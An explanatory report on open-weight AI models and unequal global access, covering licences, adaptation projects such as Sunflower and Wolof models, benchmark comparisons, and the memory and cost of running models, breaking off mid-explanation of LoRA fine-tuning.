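# Open-weight AI models and unequal access to AI

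## What is an open-weight model, and why is it said to equalize access?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Companies in the United States, France and China have released many open-weight models since 2023. Supporters argue that this equalizes access to AI because a university in Kampala or a ministry in Jakarta gets a model that it could never have afforded to build. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the developer releases and what the recipient still has to supply.

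### Weights, training and inference

Most of the models in question are language models, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Developers also call them parameters and often put the count in the model's name, so a "7B" model has about seven billion.

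Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. In training, the developer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The developer repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens to train the largest version of LLaMA, a 2023 model with 65 billion weights, according to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023).

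Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fine-tuning resumes training on a much smaller set of new examples, such as farming advice in Luganda, to adapt the model to a language or task. The developer pays the very large cost of training once, but somebody has to pay a small amount for inference every time the model is used.

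With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer sets the price, chooses which customers and countries to serve, can read what users send, and can change or retire the model. The developer has none of this control over someone who downloads published weights and runs the model themselves. That user doesn't need an account, and pays for hardware and electricity instead of a fee per token. They can also keep patient records or bank data on site and run the model without an internet connection.

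Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model but cannot revoke the copies people already hold. The developer also cannot see what people do with those copies, which protects a hospital's data but also raises concerns about misuse.

Only people who run the model themselves get all these advantages. Many people use open-weight models through hosted access, where the model runs on another company's servers. That company can see their text and charge them for using the model. They can still change hosts without changing models, but they don't get the privacy or the offline use.

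### Open weights and open source

Companies often call their open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagrees. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself, some of which it may have no right to share.

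Hardly any prominent release meets this standard. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Fully documented models do exist, but they are not the ones most people mean when they talk about open AI. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, cites OLMo, from the American institute Ai2.

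A model can have an open-source licence even if its developer withholds the training data, because the licence only governs what people may do with the files they receive. The Chinese company DeepSeek called its R1 model "fully open-source" and released it under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. But the OSAI Index, a database that rates the openness of AI models, lists R1's original training data as undocumented, apart from the company's statement that it contained 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

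Lack of access to the training data limits adaptation less than the Initiative's language might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone permit fine-tuning, compression and other changes, and the Initiative itself concedes in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. A team that wants a Luganda chatbot can start from the weights. But the team cannot learn from the weights how much Luganda the model was trained on or why it keeps getting a local custom wrong, and cannot rebuild the model on better data. The Initiative writes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that the original developer's choices become defaults for everyone downstream.

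### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

The claim that open weights equalize access first became well known with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta presented it as a way for researchers without large infrastructure to study language models, "further democratizing access" to the field. But it allowed only noncommercial use and approved applicants case by case. About a week after the release, someone leaked the weights, which Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) call predictable in *Democratising AI*.

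Later Llama models came with a licence that allowed commercial use under certain conditions. According to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), the Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. The French company Mistral AI set far fewer conditions. In September 2023 it released a small model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and promised in *Mistral 7B* (2023) that people could use it without restrictions and easily fine-tune it for any task.

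At first, Chinese developers mainly benefited from open-weight models that others had released. Many built their early models on Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering and which the company said performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek invited everyone to commercialize R1 and also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate it.

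By 2026 the largest open-weight models were Chinese, and their licence terms had become stricter. Moonshot AI released the 1.56-terabyte weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the licence, which requires a business that sells access to models to reach an agreement with Moonshot first if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot correctly calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". Seven companies soon offered hosted access to K3, most at Moonshot's own price.

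Alibaba split its Qwen3.8 family between two licences in August. The 27-billion-weight model carries Apache 2.0, while the 2.4-trillion-weight model has a custom licence with a similar clause set at $50 million, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) reports. A clinic or university that runs the larger model for its own work is unaffected, whatever its income, because the clauses cover only businesses that sell access to models or similar AI services. They could apply to a successful regional hosting company, and many people without their own hardware would reach the model through such a company.

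Meta's changes of direction show how much the supply of open-weight models depends on company strategy. After Llama, Meta turned toward closed models. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*) with Muse Glimmer, a family of models made to run on a laptop. *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, from Constellation Research, attributes this return to rising inference costs and to businesses wanting control of their models. Either motive could fade, and neither has much to do with poorer countries.

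### The argument and its supporters

Put as steps, the case for open weights as an equalizer runs like this:

1. Training a capable model costs more than most countries, universities and firms can pay.
2. A developer that publishes its weights has already paid that cost, so everyone else gets the trained model for the price of a download.
3. People who know the local language, industries and laws can then adapt the model to their own needs.
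4. The gap between those who have advanced AI and those who do not therefore narrows.

Training AI models is out of reach for most. In June 2025, upper-middle- and high-income economies held 95% of the world's co-location data-centre capacity (space that operators rent out to other firms), according to a World Bank figure quoted in *Open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (Zhao, 2026). Inference, or running a trained model, also requires data centres, at least when the model is large, and downloading the model does not provide them.

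People can also avoid the cost of training by paying for hosted access to a closed model. Many people in poorer countries already use hosted closed models, and middle-income countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. The saving on training is therefore not enough to make the case for open weights. Open weights also let people adapt and control the model, so the argument depends mostly on step 3.

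Step 4 needs a further premise, because the best-equipped firms in California and Shenzhen can download the same file as everyone else. The gap narrows only if people who had little gain more from the file than people who already had plenty, and that depends on what happens after the download.

Three groups of supporters make the argument in different ways. Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, bases it on economic development. Lin told Zhao, who writes for the state-run China Economic Net, that a developing country entering a new industry has no old equipment to protect and can apply the latest technology at once. He said it should do so in sectors where it has a comparative advantage, meaning those that suit its labour, skills and resources. Open weights lower one barrier to this. Lin doesn't claim that they lower the others, and says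 that countries need "local talent to transform the technology into local applications." The interview followed a BRICS summit after which China pledged to lead an open-source AI community for the bloc. Lin's argument is therefore in line with Chinese policy, which is a reason to check it against evidence from elsewhere but doesn't refute it.

Others care more about independence from foreign providers. In a June 2026 keynote, published by United Nations University as *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a health ministry or a start-up gains autonomy from a system it can customize and deploy without continuing licence fees. Marwala worries about a divide between countries that build AI and countries that only consume it, and thinks openness can help people cross it if governments also invest in education, research and infrastructure. But Marwala also acknowledges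 that a few countries and institutions make most of the leading models, including open ones, and that those models reflect their makers' languages and assumptions. A ministry that swaps a closed American model for an open Chinese one gains control over its copy but still depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

Open-weight models are also said to help people whom closed providers exclude or governments watch. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on work with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI tools. Closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which by Gladstein's account shuts out billions of people, and a company that stores a dissident's questions may have to hand them to the authorities. A model on the dissident's own laptop avoids both problems. This is probably the clearest case for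 open weights, since no hosted service can match the privacy of a model that sends no data off the machine. It is also the most technically demanding. Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants activists need.

### What "democratize" can mean

Supporters often call all this "democratizing" AI, but it is not always clear what they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language technology and machine learning use the term and found that 75% state no goal for the democratization they describe. Those that do state a goal mostly name wider access and use.

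Seger and colleagues separate four meanings:

- **Use:** more people can benefit from AI tools.
- **Development:** more people can help design, build and adapt them.
- **Profits:** the money that AI earns spreads beyond the companies that control it.
- **Governance:** the people whom AI affects have a say in how others build, use and share it.

Open weights most directly affect access to AI development, which ranges from building a model to adapting an existing one. More than a thousand volunteers around the world helped build BLOOM, a model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen joins much later, after its developers have made the major decisions. Open weights can also widen use, but usually only after someone builds an app or service on top of the model, and a free closed chatbot may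 spread use faster.

The link between open weights and shared profits is weaker. Open models account for 20% of usage measured in tokens but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative. Low prices save users money but do not give anyone a share of what AI companies earn, and the revenue clauses in the K3 and Qwen licences let the developers claim part of what large hosts make.

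The word "democratization" is most misleading when applied to governance. Kapoor and colleagues fairly argue that open weights let people who can modify a model decide for themselves what it should and should not do, whereas a closed developer decides for everybody. But a single company makes the decision to release the weights, on behalf of the whole world, and cannot undo it. If the public would rather restrict a certain model, democratic governance conflicts with open development, and Seger and colleagues hold that governance should take precedence. They suggest that anyone who only means "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead. That is good advice, though even "accessibility" overstates what people gain from being able to download a model.

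### Release and access

A developer releases a model by making its files available, but people have access to it only when they can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that debates about open and closed models have treated release and access as the same thing. They divide access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money that a model needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools, licences and the skill to work with them. Utility is whether the model, once running, is useful to a given person, for instance whether it handles their language.

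They applied this to four leading models of early 2025, two open-weight and two closed. To run either of the open ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek v3, on their own premises, users needed at least eight data-centre processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not counting the servers. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developers paid for the hardware, and anyone with a browser could try the models free within limits. Although Llama and DeepSeek were released far more openly, a student with a cheap laptop could use GPT-4 or Claude more easily than a self-run copy of either. The practical way for that student to use Llama or DeepSeek was also through someone else's servers.

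One of the two open models was cheaper through hosted access. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for v3, compared with $30 for GPT-4. The two open models differed more from each other in the languages they covered than from their closed rivals. DeepSeek v3's list included dozens of languages, among them Amharic, Swahili and Zulu, while Llama 3.1's had eight, none of them native to Africa.

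## Who has gained access through open weights so far?

Gains in access are easiest to count among developers, because people who adapt an open-weight model often publish the result on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The people who use what those developers build are much harder to count.

### Developers

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag the model it was derived from. The site's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. By the end of November, the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn figures. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. The counts probably differ because they use different definitions of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026)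 counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags.

Many of these derivatives don't adapt a model to a new need. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes copies repackaged for home computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Even with these excluded, Qwen accounted for 69% of the new derivatives counted in February 2026, so its popularity with developers is real.

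Downloads don't measure use any better. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so bots and automated software tests inflate the totals. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. By the end of July, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report.

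The main problem with using these counts to assess equal access is that they don't show where users are. Lambert and Brand's regional figures sort models by the headquarters of the company that released them, so a Qwen derivative made in Kampala and one made in California both count towards China's share. The totals therefore show which models developers like to build on, but not how many of those developers had little access to AI before. Finding that out requires looking at particular projects.

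The best-documented African example is Sunflower, a pair of models with 14 and 32 billion weights that the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI built on Qwen 3. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) criticise large developers for choosing languages by number of speakers, available data and likely revenue. ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages when they wrote, and Uganda alone has about 40. Much of what people have written or said in Ugandan languages is not online, so the team scanned out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. It also used Bible translations in 28 languages, some in forms that nobody speaks today.

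In Sunbird's own translation tests, the larger model beat every rival in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. The team also gives the example of a question in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, about how to apply for a passport. Sunflower listed offices to visit, while ChatGPT recognised the language but misread the question as one about distances in kilometres.

Sunflower is close to what supporters of open weights envision. A local team took a model it could not have afforded to train and added knowledge that the model's developer had little reason to collect. The China Media Project attributes the choice of Qwen to its low cost and strong performance. Sunbird has also used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga reports that Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones, and can learn speech as well as text, which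 matters where many people cannot read. Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page lists newer Sunflower models built on both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Being able to switch base models lessens the worry that a country merely swaps one foreign supplier for another. Sunbird depends on somebody abroad releasing good weights, but not on Alibaba in particular, and it keeps its books and recordings whichever model it trains next.

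Foreign companies sometimes adapt open-weight models to local languages. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, adapted to Wolof, which has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. The researchers tested the models on 63 tasks, from translation and banking questions to summaries of customer calls, and found the two largest competitive with much bigger commercial systems. They all work in France at Orange Research, the research arm of a French telecoms group that does business in Senegal. Orange is now testing the models in internal customer-care pilots and hopes eventually to use them with several million customers.

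Wolof speakers may well get better service as a result, but the organisation that gained the ability to build with AI is Orange, a large European company that could have paid for a closed model and wanted to depend less on them. Orange intends the adapted models for non-commercial use, so a start-up in Dakar that wanted to sell a Wolof chatbot would have to go back to Qwen and repeat much of the work, though it could reuse the 222,000 Wolof training instructions that Orange has published. The team also relied on a closed service, Google Translate, for nearly half of its 446,000 training examples because it found so little original Wolof text.

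### How adapted models compare with closed ones

Being able to adapt a model is worth less if a closed model does the same job better without adaptation. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), by a team drawn largely from African universities and organisations, tested this on translation. Science communicators wrote plain summaries of 230 research papers, and professional translators translated the material into six African languages, coining terms where none existed. This produced 7,605 sentences in each language. The team fine-tuned open models on most of them and held back 970, from different papers, for testing.

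They scored the translations with a version of COMET tuned for African languages. COMET is a model trained on human ratings to estimate how well a translation conveys the original. Higher scores are better, and systems can differ widely. Before fine-tuning, one older open translation model averaged 42.6 and another, NLLB, averaged 65.9. Fine-tuning raised NLLB, which has only 1.3 billion weights, to 67.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with ten worked examples in each prompt, averaged 68.3.

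| Language | From English: NLLB | From English: GPT-5.4 | Into English: NLLB | Into English: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Hausa | 63.3 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| Luganda | 70.0 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Northern Sotho | 70.7 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Yoruba | 67.3 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| isiZulu | 66.0 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

NLLB came within one point of GPT-5.4 in seven of the twelve translation directions. Five of those seven run from English into an African language, the direction that matters most for spreading scientific knowledge. This is a strong result for a model small enough to run on modest hardware. It is due more to the original developer than to the people who adapted the model locally, since fine-tuning added only 1.4 points to its score.

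The result doesn't carry over to open-weight models in general. NLLB is only a translation model, and Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with nine billion weights, reached just 57.9 after fine-tuning on the same sentences. On whole documents rather than single sentences, the best open system scored 44.0 and the best closed systems scored 48.3.

In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues examined whether human-rights monitors could replace commercial services with free models. They gave six models social media posts in Russian and Ukrainian and news reports in English, and asked whether each text described a human-rights violation or an attack on a human-rights defender. They kept the texts the same but gave the instructions in up to seven languages, including Burmese and Lingala, a language of the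 Democratic Republic of the Congo.

They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that describe a violation, and recall (R) is the share of violations that the model flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. A perfect score is 1. With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.78. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored below 0.60 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the harmless texts. They did worse than a program that flagged every text, which would have scored 0.67 because half of the texts described violations.

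But DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, which Nemkova and colleagues grouped with the commercial services, presumably because many people pay to use it through an API. If it is counted as open, the divide is between two small models and several stronger ones. Nemkova and colleagues argue that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, explains the gap better than size does. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, because DeepSeek-V3 is also much larger than Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Either way, the result is discouraging for a small charity, because the open model that worked was the one it could not run on its own machines.

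The small models were also old. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. Since the study, Google has released Gemma 4, Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B and Meta Muse Glimmer. Qwen4 models were on Qwen's Hugging Face page by 4 December 2026. A charity choosing a model today should rerun the test before relying on the 2025 scores. It should also include texts in Lingala or Burmese, since the study translated only the instructions.

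### The public

Most people will never download a model, and the usual evidence that open weights have reached them is the spread of DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* uses data from the company's own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. It finds that DeepSeek is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft connects this to DeepSeek's openness and suggests that open-source AI may bring in the next billion users.

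DeepSeek's adoption is weak evidence that open weights have widened access. Microsoft attributes it to a free chatbot that requires no credit card, availability where American services face restrictions, and partners such as Huawei that promote DeepSeek in African markets and integrate it with telecom services. A company could do all of this with a closed model. Someone in Harare who opens the DeepSeek app is using a model hosted on someone else's servers, without the advantages of running the weights. Openness may have helped indirectly, by making DeepSeek famous and letting other firms build on its models, but Microsoft's figures don't separate that effect from the effect of a free app.

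Free closed chatbots have also spread in poorer countries. Middle-income countries supplied more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Microsoft's multiple for DeepSeek compares Africa with other regions, so it cannot show whether Africans use DeepSeek more than they use ChatGPT. It is also a multiple of a small number. Microsoft estimates that 6.8% of working-age people in Ethiopia and 7.6% in Zimbabwe used any generative AI tool in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States. These estimates are rough. Twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Mauritania, all have exactly 9.3%, which suggests that Microsoft applied one regional estimate to all of them.

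The gap in everyday AI use between the global North and South grew in the second half of 2025, even though DeepSeek's free chatbot had taken off that January. By the end of the year, 24.7% of working-age people in the North used AI tools, compared with 14.1% in the South. That gap of 10.6 percentage points was up from 9.8 six months earlier. This doesn't prove that open weights had no effect, since the gap might have widened further without DeepSeek. But there is no sign yet of the narrowing that supporters of open weights predict.

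Part of the gap comes from language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, compares AI use across 147 countries and territories. Where the dominant language has little digital text, 9.9% of people used AI tools in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of these countries are also poorer, so the team adjusted for income per head, electricity, internet access and age. The remaining gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 21% of these countries' actual use (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%).

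The adjusted figure is uncertain. Two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero, and weighting reduced the comparison group's effective sample size to about 21 countries. The language classification is also crude. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as countries with a high-resource language, presumably French, which many of their people don't speak. This could hide some of the effect of language.

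Taken at face value, though, the estimate implies a rough limit on how much projects like Sunflower can increase everyday use. If every one of these countries had AI that worked well in its own language, use would rise from about 10% to about 12%. Most of the remaining gap is associated with income, infrastructure and age, which the choice of model won't change.

Closed developers can also remove a language barrier. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's free model scored 16 out of 100 on South Korea's university entrance exam in the GPT-3.5 era, 75 with GPT-4o and 100 with GPT-5. Koreans did not have to fine-tune a model to get this improvement. AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9% to 30.7% during 2025, helped by government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images. But Korean has plenty of text and tens of millions of well-off speakers, so OpenAI had good reason to improve its models'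 Korean. Acholi has neither, and for languages like it, open weights may be the only way to get a good model soon.

### Researchers

Academic researchers are the clearest example of people who gained something from open weights that hosted access could not give them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) examines what scientists can validly conclude from experiments on each kind of model.

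Researchers worry that closed models change. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version years later, although differences in hardware and software can alter the results slightly.

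A closed service also combines its model with other software, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If such a service does well at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the calculator produced the correct answers. A researcher who has the weights can run the model on its own.

People who have a model's weights can also see what it computes before it produces any words. A doctor might want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis. Most methods for estimating this use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, but a fully closed chatbot returns only text. If the doctor asks for a percentage, the number the chatbot writes may not match those probabilities. Researchers who study how models work also examine the activity of individual parts of the network, which they can't do through a chat window.

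Michaelov and colleagues don't claim that every study needs open weights. A closed model is enough to show that some AI system can do a task, or to propose solutions that people can check for themselves. Open weights aren't always enough either, since a researcher may also need the training data to learn whether a model reasons its way to an answer or has seen it before.

Researchers have evidently found the access useful. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn figures, reports that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one at the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The figures don't show how many of these researchers work in poorer countries, and anyone who wants to inspect a model's internals needs a machine that can run it.

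Among scientists, open weights mainly help those who study AI. A closed model may be better for those who want AI to help with other sciences. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. A biologist in Kampala with a dataset to analyse would probably get more from subscribing to a closed model than from downloading an open one.

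## What does it still take to run and adapt an open-weight model?

Running a downloaded model requires hardware with enough memory to hold it. A small model can run on a laptop, but the largest need racks of data-centre processors. The user also needs enough work to keep the hardware busy. Adapting the model requires examples to train it on and people who can judge the results.

### Memory

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors doing the calculation. These are usually GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once and are also called accelerators. The memory the weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits store each one:

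memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB. Quantization to 4 bits cuts this to 4 GB, which many laptops can hold, but usually reduces accuracy.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
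| Larger Sunflower model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The actual memory requirement is higher because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. That working memory grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

By this formula, Kimi K3 at 4 bits would need at least 18 accelerators with 80 GB each. Moonshot already publishes it at about 4 bits per weight, so users can't get the usual memory savings by compressing it themselves. The files take up 1.56 TB instead of 1.4 TB, partly because the format stores an extra scaling factor for each block of weights. That raises the minimum to 20 accelerators. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 accelerators because the software has to split each layer evenly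 across them, and 32 was the only even split that fitted.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active weights per token. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts.

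Newer accelerators have more memory, so K3 needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, and says the model barely fits on a single B300 server. Their *Kimi K3* setup guide calls for several servers to handle production traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to the hosting company Northflank. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is K3 with further training and has the same 2.8 trillion weights.

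### What a smaller machine gives up

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated how much capability people lose by using less hardware, comparing models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it.

The best open-weight models are much closer to the closed ones. Mozilla put their lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cited a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Since then, K3.1 Pro has narrowed the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights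 came out. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The lag also varies by field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

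Most users would hardly notice a three-month lag, but that figure is for K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. A clinic with one GPU can't run a model that large, so Mozilla's 23-point gap is a better guide to what the clinic gives up by keeping its data on site. Whether the gap matters depends on the task. A small model may be good at sorting patients' messages but poor at working through a difficult diagnosis.

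### Why small users rent

Someone who has the hardware pays for it whether or not anyone is using the model. The cost of each token therefore depends on how busy the machine is:

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and can produce 1,000 tokens a second. At full load, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $0.56 per million. If people use it only 5% of the time, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour and the cost rises to about $11 per million. The same arithmetic applies to a machine the user has bought, with the purchase price spread over its working life.

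Hyperstack's run of K3 is an extreme example. Its 32 accelerators cost $64 an hour at a discount rate and produced a total of 14 tokens a second across four simultaneous requests, or about $1,270 per million tokens. According to the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for hosted access, plus $3 per million input tokens. To match the output price, Hyperstack's machines would have had to produce nearly 1,200 tokens a second.

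This demonstration used older accelerators joined by ordinary network cables, so it understates how well K3 can run. vLLM's developers got 118 tokens a second for a single user from 16 newer accelerators, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. But a small organization would struggle to keep either cluster busy, while a hosting company can do so by combining requests from thousands of customers.

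Even a cheap machine is hard to justify for light use. The $2-an-hour machine in the example costs about $1,460 a month if it runs all the time. The same money would buy 97 million output tokens from K3, a far more capable model, ignoring the charge for input. A team can rent a machine for a few hours to translate an archive, but a chatbot that patients may need at any time of night has to have one running continuously.

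Large companies can save money by running models themselves. Stripe, a payments company that handles 50 million requests a day, cut its inference costs by 73% when it moved to open models running on vLLM, according to the trade publication UC Today. Open weights therefore lower costs most reliably for organizations with heavy workloads, few of which lacked access to AI before.

People who rent avoid buying hardware and hiring someone to maintain it, but they again depend on a provider. The option to switch hosts helps them only if another host offers the same model on better terms.

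Prices for hosted models have mostly fallen. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months. But on 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in list prices that Mozilla recorded for an open model. The increase would not have affected anyone running DeepSeek on their own hardware, but a start-up that had built its service around the old price had to pay more or find another host.

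### Where the hardware is

Most countries have no large-scale AI hardware to rent within their borders. University of Oxford researchers found AI accelerators in cloud data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training advanced models, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study covered nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies, so countries missing from the list may still have some accelerators at smaller local hosts or in university clusters.

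New construction is unlikely to change the pattern soon. Over 90% of leading AI firms' projected computing capacity is in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

South Africa has 64 data centres of all kinds, Morocco 14 and Egypt 13. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes how African businesses and researchers have long relied on cloud services in Europe or the United States. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and they raise the cost of every token by leaving expensive accelerators idle. A small model on a charged laptop keeps working when both the power and the internet fail.

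Small models are also easier to download on slow connections. At 20 megabits a second, a 4 GB model takes about 27 minutes to download, and K3, at 1.56 TB, takes a little over a week. Hyperstack downloaded K3 to each of its four servers in about half an hour.

### Adapting a model

Fine-tuning used to need much more memory than inference. Training software typically stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes, such as the direction of the latest change and a running average of earlier ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them.

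The weights in a language model form large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices. At "rank 16", one has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and the other has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them together gives a full-sized grid of corrections, which the software adds to the original:

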